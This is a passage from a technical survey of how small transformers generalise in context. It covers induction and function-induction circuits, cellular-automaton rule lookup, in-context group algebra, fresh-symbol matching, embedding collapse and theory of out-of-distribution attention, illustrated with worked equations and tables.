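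They also tried, without success, to produce function induction in a small three-layer transformer. After training on an equal mix of ordinary and off-by-one sums, it couldn't infer from five examples which rule applied, and got 54 per cent of the ordinary sums and 42 per cent of the off-by-one sums right. Another version, trained on ordinary and off-by-two sums, had apparently learned to give the answer halfway between the two, whatever the examples showed. It scored 76 per cent on off-by-one sums, which it had never seen, but only 16 and 11 per cent on the two rules it was trained on, so the higher score doesn't seem to reflect out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation.

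### How do these circuits differ from two-layer copying?

Both circuits depend on composing attention layers, and both match the current position to an earlier one. But they compose layers differently from the copying circuit, where the previous-token head changes which position the induction head attends to. In off-by-one addition, path patching showed that the previous-token heads change what the function induction heads pass on. Similarly, symbol abstraction heads supply the variable that symbolic induction heads pass on, and this variable determines where the retrieval heads attend.

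The difference matters for the bridge subspace that Song and colleagues propose, which links earlier OV circuits to later QK circuits. When a later head passes on what an earlier one wrote, the relevant product is $W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ instead of $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$, and their experiments didn't test this OV-to-OV connection. The last step of the ABA circuit is closer to their definition because the retrieval heads use QK circuits for matching, but the information they match on reaches the final position through two earlier heads.

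Both circuits also involve three groups of heads acting in sequence, while copying needs two. Off-by-one addition further depends on other layers to calculate the expected answer, which the model compares with the actual one. Composing attention layers can explain how the model transfers "+1" to a new sum, but not how it calculates that 3 + 3 is 6.

The two studies show how trained models solve the task, but neither proves that three attention steps are the minimum. Because the ABA prompts have a fixed format, two attention layers could be enough. Some heads in the first layer could copy `ks` and `ixe` to the final position by looking back a set number of tokens, while others detected the repeats in the complete lines. The second layer could then fetch the rule, and a feedforward network could select the right token.

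### A hand-built network for symbols

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) designed a transformer that handles roles exactly. They wrote a program for filling in templates and compiled it into the network's weights, without training. The network has no feedforward layers, and its attention is discrete, so a head selects one position instead of averaging over several.

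In one task, the example turns `B C V D E` into `D E V B C`, so the rule is to swap whatever stands on either side of `V`. Given `F G V J K L`, the network must produce `J K L V F G`. The two sides can have different lengths, so copying from a fixed distance doesn't work. The network first labels every symbol in the prompt with the part of the template it belongs to. It then produces the answer with two operations:

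- To continue a part that it has already started, it copies the next symbol. After `J` it produces `K`, because `K` followed `J` in the question. This is what an induction head does.
- To start a new part, it finds the same kind of part in the example's answer and checks which kind came next. It then fetches the content of that kind of part from the new question. After `J K L`, this gives `V`, and after `V` it gives `F G`.

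The second operation resembles the last two stages of the ABA circuit, where the model predicts a role and then retrieves the token that fills it. In the hand-built network, the roles contain no information about the tokens, because the designers stored roles and tokens in separate parts of the residual stream.

Smolensky and colleagues also prove that their programming language can express any computable function, so attention layers can in principle process abstract roles without feedforward layers. They stress that the result concerns what transformers can compute, not what they can learn, and leave open whether trained language models work the same way.

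## Can small transformers apply rules that were absent from their training?

Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch choose all of its data, so they can leave out a rule and be sure it is new to the model. Nobody can do this with a large language model. Four recent studies took this approach, and in each the models often solved problems that their training had not covered. But the studies left out very different things, and not all of them required the model to infer a rule.

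### Looking up a case and inferring a rule

A model can continue a prompt of the form $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots, x_n$ in two ways. First, if $x_n$ is the same as some earlier $x_i$, it can copy $f(x_i)$. This works for any $f$ and requires no knowledge of what kind of rule $f$ is.

If $x_n$ hasn't occurred before, the model has to infer $f(x_n)$ from examples with different inputs. It can do this only if it treats some rules as more likely than others, because the examples alone fit every value of $f(x_n)$ equally well. In the lettuce prompt, the useful assumption is that labels follow categories.

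The boundary between lookup and inference depends on what counts as the same case. A model that represents both lettuce and celery simply as "vegetable" can label celery by looking up the label of lettuce, so some apparent inference may be lookup with a better representation. We can still test for inference, but success on a new rule is evidence of it only if the prompt doesn't already contain the case the model needs.

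### Cellular automata with unseen rules

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change together, one step at a time, according to the same local rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its left and right neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so a rule is a table with eight entries, each 0 or 1, and there are $2^8 = 256$ rules.

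In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on 203 of these rules, used another 28 to choose the best version of each model, and tested the models on the remaining 25. They kept rules in the same set if swapping left and right, or 0 and 1, turns one into the other, so no test rule was equivalent to a training rule. Each prompt showed the first four rows of a ring of 16 cells, written out as one sequence, and the model had to predict the next six rows.

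The models predicted nearly every cell correctly on the test rules, even when they had to continue from their own predictions. They did equally well on two harder versions, one with three states per cell and one on a two-dimensional grid with neighbourhoods of five cells. The two-dimensional version has about 4.3 billion possible rules, and training covered only about 316,000 of them, so the models can't have succeeded by memorising rules.

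We can follow the mechanism by hand with Rule 110:

| Neighbourhood | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model doesn't see this table. Suppose it sees only the following rows of a ring of eight cells, and has to predict the second cell of row 2:

```
row 0:  0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
row 1:  0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0
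row 2:  0 ?
```

The first three cells of row 1, which are 0 0 1, determine the answer. The same combination occurs in the second to fourth cells of row 0, and the cell below its centre is 1, so the answer is 1.

The trained models do this in two steps. In the first layer, each cell gathers four cells from the row above: the three that produced its own value and the three that will produce the next cell's value, two of which are shared. In the second layer, a head compares the next cell's neighbourhood with the neighbourhoods that produced earlier cells, attends to the cells whose neighbourhoods match, and copies their values. This is the copying circuit, except that the trace holds a neighbourhood instead of the previous token, and on a two-dimensional grid the cells in that neighbourhood can be far apart in the sequence.

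### When the needed case is missing

The third cell of row 2 depends on the neighbourhood 0 1 1, which has not yet occurred. Rule 110 maps it to 1, but the prompt does not determine this. The rows so far have shown four of the rule's eight entries, so 16 rules still fit, and eight of them map 0 1 1 to 0.

Kazemian and colleagues derive the best possible prediction for rules whose entries are independent of each other. If a neighbourhood $c$ has occurred $n_c$ times, and state $y$ followed it $n_{c,y}$ times, the probability of $y$ is

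$$P(y \mid c) = \frac{n_{c,y} + \alpha}{n_c + V\alpha} .$$

Here $V$ is the number of states, and $\alpha$ is a constant that is close to zero if the rule involves no chance. If a neighbourhood has not occurred earlier, the formula gives $1/V$, which is a probability of 1/2 for cells that are 0 or 1. The researchers therefore chose test prompts in which the rows shown contained every possible neighbourhood.

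The near-perfect scores therefore measure lookup. Lookup is still a real ability here, because the model must assemble the right cells from a flattened sequence, and a stored list of the training rules would not help. But if all 256 rules are equally likely, the entries of a rule carry no information about each other, so no predictor could do better than lookup. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would infer a missing entry from related entries. One could test this by training only on rules that treat left and right alike, so that 110 and 011 always have the same next value, and then testing the model on 011 with prompts that contain 110 but not 011.

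Kazemian and colleagues also trained models on probabilistic rules, in which each neighbourhood determines only the probability of each state. With three states per cell, the models' predictions differed from the counting formula's by at most 0.003 nats (a unit used here for the distance between two probability distributions). They differed from the true probabilities by about 0.09 nats, as we would expect of a model that counts matching cases.

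To test the circuit, the researchers blocked attention either to the neighbourhood cells in the first layer or to the matching cells in the second. Each intervention lowered accuracy in all three versions of the task, but blocking the same number of random cells had little effect. A linear classifier could also read the neighbourhood from the model's vectors after the first layer, and the prediction after the second layer's attention. These results are good evidence that the model makes its predictions by composing two attention layers, since the second layer can match only what the first has gathered. Feedforward networks matter less. Models with several first-layer heads and no feedforward network in that layer did as well as models with one head and a feedforward network to separate the gathered cells.

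### A missing entry in a familiar rule

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, also used cellular automata, but trained each model on a single rule and hid part of it. The main test used Rule 150, in which a cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are 1 (the XOR function). The model got no feedback on its prediction for the next value wherever the hidden neighbourhood occurred.

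Gray chose XOR because interpolation, which means predicting a case from similar ones, fails on it. Suppose the hidden neighbourhood is 101, for which the right value is 0. The three neighbourhoods that differ from it in one cell (001, 111 and 100) all give 1. The three that differ in two cells give 0, and 010, which differs in all three, gives 1. Now let these seven cases vote, with weights $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge w_3 \ge 0$ that don't increase with distance. The votes for the right answer minus the votes for the wrong one come to

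$$3w_2 - 3w_1 - w_3 \le 0 ,$$

so similarity never favours the right answer. The same holds for the other seven neighbourhoods, and Gray proves related results for several standard prediction methods.

Two-layer transformers nevertheless often recovered the missing entry when trained for longer. After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs reached at least 70 per cent accuracy on it. For the six entries that no shorter run had recovered, Gray then trained for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

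The information came from later rows. In training, each model predicted four rows, using each prediction as the input for the next. A wrong value for the hidden neighbourhood in one row caused errors at visible cells in the next, and training corrected those errors. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that the visible cells of two rows always determine the hidden values, while those of one row never do. A rule with five-cell neighbourhoods and 8 of its 32 entries hidden showed the same dependence. Models that predicted four rows averaged 97 per cent accuracy on the hidden entries, while those that predicted only one averaged 63 per cent, about the same as always giving the most common hidden value.

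So the training data contained the entry's consequences, although the labels omitted the entry itself. Gray's proof rules out inferring the entry from its similarity to the seven visible ones, but training worked it out from those seven together with what happens next, which the proof allows. The result contradicts the view that transformers can only interpolate, if interpolating means inferring from similarity to visible entries. The model learned the entry through changes to its weights, so this isn't in-context learning. At test time, it applies a rule it already has rather than looking up a case or inferring a rule from examples.

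Composed attention layers don't seem to do the essential step either. After the first layer, a linear classifier could read the neighbours' values with about 75 per cent accuracy and their XOR with 57 per cent. After the second layer, its accuracy on the XOR rose to 98 per cent. Gray proves that one attention layer to fetch the neighbours and one feedforward network to combine them are enough for any three-cell rule. A convolutional network, which has no attention, also reached 100 per cent accuracy.

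### New pairs of familiar operations

Gray's second experiment comes closer to in-context learning. The model receives five numbers from 0 to 63, called $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and $u$, and has to find two operations for which

$$(a \circ_1 b) \circ_2 c = d .$$

It then writes $e = a \circ_1 b$, applies the second operation to $e$ and $u$, and names both operations. For example, if the numbers are 5, 3, 18, 22 and 9, applying XOR to the binary digits of 5 and 3 gives 6, and applying OR to 6 and 18 gives 22. No other possible pair of operations gives 22, so the model should write 6 and then 15, which is 6 OR 9.

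Seven operations give 49 ordered pairs, and Gray left each pair out of training in turn. Each operation still appeared in training in both positions, so only the combination was new. Accuracy on the missing pair averaged 41.8 per cent and ranged from 9 to 73 per cent, while accuracy on the trained pairs was 88 to 94 per cent. The best interpolation method Gray tried averaged 4.3 per cent.

The model has to infer from a single worked case which two operations were applied, when that pair never occurred together in training. It does this unreliably, even though the training data contained enough information. Gray wrote a program that learned a table for each operation from the training pairs and then tried every pair, and it scored above 99 per cent on the seven missing pairs for which Gray lists its results.

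Writing out the intermediate results also helped. On the four pairs Gray studied most closely, average accuracy fell from 53 to 21 per cent when the model only had to name the operations. The written steps may help because the model can build on them, or because they provide more feedback in training. Either way, the architecture alone doesn't explain the success.

### Algebra with letters that change meaning

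Some prompts in *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) omit the needed case but contain enough information to work it out. The task uses groups, which are sets with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and obeys a few laws. For instance, the hours on a clock form a group under addition, in which 9 plus 5 is 2.

The main model has four layers. The researchers trained it on sequences of 200 facts such as `pf=p`, which means that p combined with f gives p. They reassigned the 16 letters to group elements at random in every sequence, so `p` could stand for 1 in one sequence and 7 in the next. The model therefore can't store a fixed meaning for any letter. (All 16 letters were common in training, though, so this doesn't test symbols the model has never met.)

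Copying an answer from the prompt solves most of the training problems. If the question is `kc=` and the prompt contains `kc=f`, a head in the last layer attends to `f` and raises its probability. If the prompt contains only the reversed fact, `ck=f`, the same head copies `f` from that. This can give the wrong answer, because in some groups the order of the two elements matters. The head raised the probability of the token it attended to over 97 per cent of the time, even when that token was the wrong answer.

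The more important test removes both the fact and its reverse from the prompt. The model was still almost perfectly accurate when it had enough other facts. Todd and colleagues identify two strategies it uses in these cases.

The first is to recognise the identity, the element that leaves every other element unchanged, as 0 does in addition. If `dc=c` has occurred, then d is the identity and the answer to `dp=` must be p. One head raises the probability of both letters in the question, d and p. The copying head attends to earlier facts about the identity and lowers the probability of d, which leaves p. When the researchers inserted a false fact that made another letter look like the identity, the copying head lowered the probability of that letter instead.

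The second strategy is cancellation. Consider this prompt, a shortened version of one of theirs:

```
pf=p, pp=e, pn=f, ee=n, ae=f, pe=
```

In a group, combining p with different elements gives different results, so the first three facts rule out p, e and f as answers to `pe=`. Combining different elements with e also gives different results, so `ee=n` rules out n. Of the five letters that have occurred in connected facts, only a is left. That answer is correct if p, e, a, n and f stand for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, with addition modulo 5.

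No fact in this prompt has *a* as its answer, so the model can't copy the answer from an earlier fact and has to infer it from facts about other combinations. Todd and colleagues found that the output of the last attention layer represents the letters in the group and the letters ruled out in two separate subspaces. When they transferred the contents of the first subspace from one sequence to another, the model gave the answer predicted by subtracting the ruled-out letters from the group 99.8 per cent of the time. They had trained the subspace to produce this effect, so the result is stronger evidence that such a subspace exists than of how the model uses it.

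They also made test sets that each require a particular strategy. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Strategy needed | 50 facts in the prompt | 100 facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a fact | 100 | 100 |
| Copying a reversed fact | 98 | 99 |
| Recognising the identity | 99 | 100 |
| Cancellation | 97 | 92 |
| Chaining facts by associativity | 60 | 57 |

The last row uses the law $(ab)d = a(bd)$. The model has to combine three facts, `ab=c`, `bd=e` and `ae=f`, to infer that `cd=f`. It learned to solve such problems last, and only partly.

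### How new were the unseen groups?

There are exactly five groups with eight elements. The training data included two of them, and the model was almost perfect on the other three. The tables of combinations for those three never occurred in training, under any assignment of letters, so in that sense the model handled new rules.

But it had learned the laws that all groups share, and the new groups obey them too. Todd and colleagues also tested structures that are not groups. Performance was worse on quasigroups, which obey the cancellation law but need not have an identity or be associative, and it collapsed on magmas, whose tables can be arbitrary. If the table is arbitrary and the needed fact is missing, no model could infer the answer from the other facts, just as the rows of the automaton didn't determine the value for 0 1 1.

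So this model does more than look up cases, but it infers only within a family of rules whose laws it learned in training. Todd and colleagues argue that identity recognition and cancellation differ in kind from copying, including copying based on similarity. The cancellation example supports their argument because the answer depends on how several facts together narrow the possibilities.

Composing attention layers is part of the explanation. To find `kc=f`, the copying head must match both letters of the question against a fact, so earlier layers must already have moved k and c to the position that head attends to. This resembles an induction circuit with two tokens of context. For the other strategies, several heads in the last layer add their results, some raising and others lowering the probability of a letter. The analysis focuses on the last layer, so it doesn't show how many earlier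 steps these strategies need.

### Applying a pattern to new arguments

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, trace a complete circuit for a task that requires substitution. Their model has an encoder, which reads the whole prompt in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the answer while attending to the encoder's output. Each has two layers with eight heads per layer. A prompt defines some symbols as colours and others as functions, as in this example (with the question moved to the end):

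```
A=red | B=blue | D=pink | B S D=pink blue pink | A S B=
```

The function S takes the symbols on either side of it and gives the colour of the second, then the first, then the second again, so the right answer is "blue red blue". The prompt contains an example of S with different arguments, so copying its colours would give the wrong answer.

The circuit works in three steps:

1. It replaces the colours in the definition with positions. Pink belongs to D, which is third in `B S D`, and blue belongs to B, which is first. The definition becomes 3, 1, 3.
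2. It attaches the positions in the question to the colours. A is first in `A S B`, so red gets 1, and B is third, so blue gets 3.
3. It goes through 3, 1, 3 and each time attends to the colour with the same number. This gives blue, red, blue.

After training on 10,000 prompts, the model answered 94 per cent of 2,000 test prompts correctly. Every test prompt combined symbol meanings and functions in a new way, but nearly all of the individual parts must have occurred in training. A function with two arguments produces two to five colours, so there are at most $4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60$ patterns, and the training prompts contained at least 20,000 function definitions. The test therefore mainly measures whether this model can handle new combinations of familiar parts.

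A second model makes the result more convincing. Its functions take up to five arguments and produce up to 16 colours, which allows about 150 billion patterns of the maximum length alone. The model can't have been trained on more than a tiny share of these, yet it scored 96 per cent. Tang and colleagues also found a similar circuit in it.

Tang and colleagues tested the first model's circuit by swapping the position information of the two arguments in the question. The head that writes the answer then attended to the other colour, as predicted, and accuracy fell from 94 to 76 per cent. Randomly shuffling the position information didn't have this systematic effect. The swap changed only some of the answers because other heads do similar work. They also looked for function vectors but found no linearly readable information about which function a prompt used. The model seems to apply the definition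 without first forming a separate representation of the function.

Like the automaton circuit, this circuit finds an earlier case and uses it, but it also replaces the case's contents, which takes more than two attention steps. The final head matches positions that reach it through two chains. In the first, each symbol in the definitions gets its position from the question, and each colour then gets that position from its symbol. In the second, colours in the function's definition get positions from the function's arguments, and a decoder head then reads them in order. Each chain has three attention steps, including the final match.

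The circuit also depends on the prompt's format. When Tang and colleagues moved the function symbol to the front, so that `A S B` became `S A B`, accuracy fell to chance. The prompt still contained everything needed to infer the rule, but the learned circuit relied on the function symbol being in second place.

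## How unfamiliar can the symbols be before matching fails?

An induction head matches tokens by comparing their vectors, so it can match a new token only if its matrices work on that token's vector. The characters in `!%` have well-trained vectors, but a fresh symbol is a token whose embedding was never trained on the task, or never trained at all, so its vector could point in any direction.

A simplified version of the copying circuit shows why the direction matters. Matching works because the product $W = W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ acts like a multiple of the identity. Suppose that training builds this product only out of the $n$ tokens it meets, whose embeddings are perpendicular and have length 1:

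$$W = \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i e_i^\top .$$

A training token then scores $\lambda$ against its own trace. A fresh symbol with embedding $u$, also of length 1, scores

$$u^\top W u = \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u \cdot e_i)^2 ,$$

so only the part of $u$ that lies along training tokens counts. For a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the score averages $\lambda n/d$. With 64 tokens in 64 dimensions this is the full $\lambda$, and a fresh symbol matches as well as any other. With 64 tokens in 768 dimensions it is only $0.083\lambda$. If there are ten visible positions and $\lambda = 5$, attention to the match falls from 94 per cent to 14, hardly better than an even spread.

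A large language model has many more tokens than embedding dimensions, so the tokens it was trained on probably span most of the embedding space. But each attention head reads only a small subspace, and a new vector may have only a small component in that subspace.

### Classifying patterns of fresh symbols

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, study this problem with template tasks. A template is a string with placeholders, and each training example fills the placeholders with symbols. One task has two templates, here filled with the names `a` and `b`:

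```
a=1; b=-1; print(a)     label: +1
a=1; b=-1; print(b)     label: -1
```

The test uses variable names that never occur in training, so the model has to learn how the names relate to each other.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a transformer with one attention layer and a feedforward network can do this for any set of templates, as long as no string fits two of them. The proof treats an extremely wide network in which only the last layer learns and all other weights, including the embeddings, keep their random starting values. With $n$ training examples, the error on a string of fresh symbols is at most

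$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta - e^{-cn}$, where $C$ and $c$ depend on the task. The number $\rho$ measures the variety of symbols. It is 1 divided by the highest probability, over all templates, that any one symbol fills a placeholder. If each example draws two names from 100 equally likely ones, $\rho$ is 50. Both $n$ and $\rho$ must grow for the error to vanish, and even the simple task above needed a surprisingly large number of examples.

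In the easiest template task, the model must label pairs of equal symbols, such as AA, as +1 and pairs of different symbols, such as AB, as −1. The test strings CC and CD share no symbols with any training string, so a method that compares strings position by position rates both as equally dissimilar to all the training strings. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that fully connected networks fail on new symbols for essentially this reason, however much training data they get. Attention also compares the symbols within a string, so it can detect that the two symbols in CC are equal even if C never appeared in training.

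Here a single attention layer generalises to entirely new symbols, so this kind of generalisation doesn't require composing attention layers. But the model only has to choose between fixed labels and never has to output a new symbol.

### Why copying a fresh symbol is harder

In the simplest copying task, the input is one symbol and the correct output is the same symbol. The model is trained on A, B and C, then tested on D. There is only one position to attend to, so success depends on whether the OV circuit carries the symbol to the output.

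Early in training, each example changes the OV circuit roughly along its own direction, such as $e_A e_A^\top$ for A. These changes add up to the same kind of sum as in the matching example above, which does little for D when there are many dimensions. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large embedding dimension, the first moments of training reduce the training loss but not the loss on fresh symbols. The theorem covers only the start of training, but in their experiments wide models also failed at the task after training.

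They propose a small change to each head:

$$W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK} + aI, \qquad W_{OV} \leftarrow W_{OV} + bI,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two extra numbers that the model learns. The identity matrix treats all directions alike, including those that no training token has used. With $b$, the loss on a fresh symbol provably falls from the start. With $a$, models needed about a tenth as much data on several template tasks. The change also helped slightly on ordinary text. It added 288 parameters to GPT-2's 117 million and lowered perplexity on the WikiText-103 corpus from 16.83 to 16.40 (lower is better).

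Adding $aI$ makes a head attend to earlier copies of the current token. This doesn't immediately produce an induction head, which has to attend to the token after the copy.

Pretrained models may already have learned some of this general matching. Boix-Adserà and colleagues point out that some heads in GPT-2 have unusually strong diagonals, and that a pretrained GPT-2 learned to distinguish ABA from ABB patterns better than a randomly initialised one.

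### When do shared names mislead a classifier?

Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, extend the theory to logistic loss, which is a more usual choice for classification. They also fix the set of labels and freeze everything except the last layer. Their main result compares the trained classifier with an ideal one that sees only templates and never names. If the trained classifier gives a fresh string $x$ the score $f(x)$, and the ideal one gives it $S(x)$, then

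$$|f(x) - S(x)| \le B(x, \delta)$$

with probability at least $1 - r e^{-np/8} - \delta$. Here $r$ is the number of templates, $p$ is the probability of the rarest one, and $B$ is a bound that depends on accidental overlaps between examples. The sign of the score decides the label, so the trained classifier is right whenever the ideal score is on the correct side of zero by more than $B$. With two equally common templates and 100 examples, $r e^{-np/8}$ is only 0.4 per cent, so the guarantee depends mostly on $B$.

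An overlap, or collision, occurs when two examples happen to use the same name. This makes them look more or less alike than their templates alone would. If each example uses two names from a pool of ten, two examples collide 38 per cent of the time. With a pool of 100, the rate falls to 4 per cent.

The arrangement of the collisions matters as well as their number. Guan and Bradic represent them as a graph in which each example is a point and each collision is a line. Two datasets can have the same name frequencies and the same number of collisions, yet classifiers trained on them can differ in how well they handle fresh symbols. Collisions may be concentrated on a few examples, or their effects may cancel out. The diversity measure $\rho$ can't distinguish these cases.

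The theorem has several conditions:

- No string fits two templates, and every template has a positive probability.
- Renaming all the tokens consistently doesn't change how similar the model finds two strings.
- The model's measure of similarity can tell the templates apart.
- The test string uses only fresh symbols in its placeholders.

The ideal classifier also needs a large enough margin, which it has if regularisation, the penalty on large weights, is weak enough.

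Guan and Bradic also tested the two identity terms by setting $a$ and $b$ each to 0 or 100. Adding $a$ to the QK circuit mattered most for classifying ABA and ABB, while adding $b$ to the OV circuit mattered most for outputting the most common of three tokens. This fits the circuits' roles, since QK determines where a head attends and OV determines what it passes on from those tokens.

### Fresh symbols can become indistinguishable

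Both theories keep the embeddings fixed at random values, so a symbol unseen in training stays as distinct from other symbols as a familiar one. Ordinary training does not preserve this distinctness. Many models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them as outputs, so when a model learns not to predict tokens that never occur, their embeddings move too.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, show that these vectors can collapse to nearly the same one. Let $W_i$ and $W_j$ be the vectors of two tokens that never occur in training. After one step of gradient descent, the new vectors $W_i'$ and $W_j'$ satisfy

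$$\|W_i' - W_j'\| \le \left(1 - \eta\gamma + \eta R^2 p\right) \|W_i - W_j\| .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay (which shrinks all weights at every step), $R$ is the maximum length of the vectors that enter the output layer, and $p$ is the highest probability that the model gives either token on any training example. As the model learns that the two tokens never occur, $p$ approaches zero. Once $R^2 p$ is less than $\gamma$, the two tokens' vectors move closer together at every step.

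Lazić and colleagues saw a similar collapse with AdamW, an optimiser used to train many large models, even without weight decay. So weight decay can't be the only cause. Another likely cause is that training pushes all absent tokens away from the model's usual outputs in much the same direction.

Collapse makes matching much harder. Suppose two fresh symbols have embeddings of length 1 with a dot product of 0.9, and an induction head gives the right one a score of $\lambda$ and the wrong one $0.9\lambda$. With $\lambda = 5$, the right one gets 62 per cent of the attention, compared with 99 per cent if the embeddings were perpendicular. Getting back to 99 per cent would require $\lambda = 50$.

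To separate this problem from the difficulty of output, Lazić and colleagues trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems. In a small example, the model is given the rule "If A then B" and the fact A, and has to decide whether B is true. It must write out its reasoning before it answers, which requires copying symbols. Standard models failed when even one symbol was new, because they either ignored it or wrote a familiar symbol in its place.

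The researchers then added heads that send the embeddings of attended tokens directly to the output. When trained on 9,600 different symbols, these models solved a problem in which only the symbol in the question was new. Models trained on 600 or 2,400 symbols could also do this early in training but later lost the ability. When all the symbols were new, every model with ordinary trainable embeddings failed, however varied its training.

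Freezing the embeddings at their random starting values also solved this harder case, as did resetting them every 100 steps, given enough variety or the extra copying heads. When the resets stopped after 10,000 steps, the fresh embeddings collapsed again to a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Most models with copying heads still succeeded, apparently because they attended very sharply, which fits the calculation above.

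Released language models show some collapse as well. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens that Google deliberately left unused. Lazić and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between their embeddings in the instruction-tuned versions:

| Model size (parameters) | Unused tokens | Ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.23 | 0.02 |
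| 27 billion | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The smallest model needed about 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on logic problems to reach 90 per cent accuracy when the symbols were the unused tokens, and fewer than 500 when they were adjectives or letters. In the larger models the unused tokens are still fairly distinct, so these models may match them more easily than they output them.

### Inputs that mix or leave the familiar directions

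A new input can be a mixture of familiar vectors rather than a new symbol. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how such inputs affect one layer of softmax attention.

Each of their prompts contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, where the hidden vector $w$ changes from prompt to prompt. Each input is one of $K$ perpendicular feature vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$ of length 1, which occur equally often. The query repeats one of these vectors, so the model can find its earlier occurrences and copy their answer. An input and its answer share a position, so this task doesn't need a previous-token head.

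If $Q$ is the matrix that compares the query with earlier inputs, the two kinds of attention weight are

$$\alpha_v = v^\top Q v, \qquad \beta_{v',v} = v'^\top Q v .$$

For a query $v$, $\alpha_v$ is the score of the correct feature and $\beta_{v',v}$ the score of a wrong one. The share of attention on the correct feature is

$$\mathrm{Attn}_v = \frac{e^{\alpha_v}}{e^{\alpha_v} + \sum_{v' \ne v} e^{\beta_{v',v}}} .$$

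Deng and colleagues derive the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for any perpendicular set of new features. Their formulas are equivalent to using the matrix

$$Q = c\left(\sum_{k} v_k v_k^\top - \bar v \bar v^\top\right), \qquad \bar v = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_k v_k ,$$

where $c$ grows as training gets more accurate. The sum is the simplified matching matrix from the start of this section. The other term lowers every score between training features by the same amount, $c/K$, so the softmax cancels it. It no longer cancels when the new features are mixtures of old ones.

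Take $K = 2$ and $c = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$, the value for the error target in their simulations. On the training features, $\alpha = 1.1$ and $\beta = -1.1$, so 90 per cent of the attention goes to the correct one. Now rotate both features by an angle $\theta$ within their plane:

$$u_1 = \cos\theta\, v_1 + \sin\theta\, v_2, \qquad u_2 = -\sin\theta\, v_1 + \cos\theta\, v_2 .$$

For the query $u_1$, this gives $\alpha = \tfrac{c}{2}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$ and $\beta = -\tfrac{c}{2}\cos 2\theta$. For $u_2$, the sine has a plus sign. Alternatively, we can tilt each feature out of the plane, towards a new direction of its own, in which case $\alpha - \beta = c\cos^2\theta$. The attention on the correct feature is then:

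| Angle | Rotated in the plane, query $u_1$ | Rotated in the plane, query $u_2$ | Tilted out of the plane, either query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10° | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| 22.5° | 75% | 93% | 87% |
| 45° | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Small shifts within the same subspace add little error. If $A$ is the attention on the correct feature, the paper's formula for a query's contribution to the error reduces to $(1-A)^2/2$ when $K = 2$. This is 0.005 on the training features, 0.011 for $u_1$ at 10 degrees, and 0.125 for a model at chance. But features perpendicular to the whole training subspace make $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both zero, so the model is at chance on every query.

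The model also does no better than guessing on $u_1$ at 45 degrees, although $u_1$ contains only familiar directions. At that angle, $u_1$ equals $\bar v$, the direction that both training features share. Training only required the model to distinguish $v_1$ from $v_2$, and the shared direction doesn't help with that, so the head doesn't use it.

The theory covers linear regression with one attention layer, so it describes a limit on matching in general rather than on the two-layer copying circuit specifically. In that circuit, the first head's OV circuit must also preserve the new vector when it writes the trace.

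### New rules made of familiar ones

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shifts the hidden rule but not the inputs. The examples again follow $y = w \cdot x$, plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, but $w$ comes from an $r$-dimensional subspace. The model is a single layer of linear attention, which has no softmax. With long prompts, its prediction approaches $x \cdot Pw$, where $P$ keeps only the part of $w$ that lies along directions seen in training.

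If all training rules come from one subspace, and the test rules come from a subspace at an angle $\theta$ to it, the error approaches

$$r \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2 .$$

For $r = 5$ and an angle of 45 degrees, that is 2.5 plus the noise. More examples in the prompt don't help, because the model discards part of the rule.

The result changes if each training prompt takes its rule from one of two perpendicular subspaces. $P$ then covers both subspaces, and with long enough prompts the error approaches $\sigma^2$ at every angle between them, even though rules that mix the two had zero probability in training. A small six-layer GPT-2 model behaved the same way. It also learned mixtures of three cosine functions after training on each function separately.

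Kwon and colleagues suggest that many reported cases of out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation occur because the test rules, though new, lie within the span of the training rules. This would make the generalisation real but limited. Lying within the span is not always enough, though, as the query at 45 degrees shows for shifted inputs and softmax attention.

### What did the symbolised prompts test?

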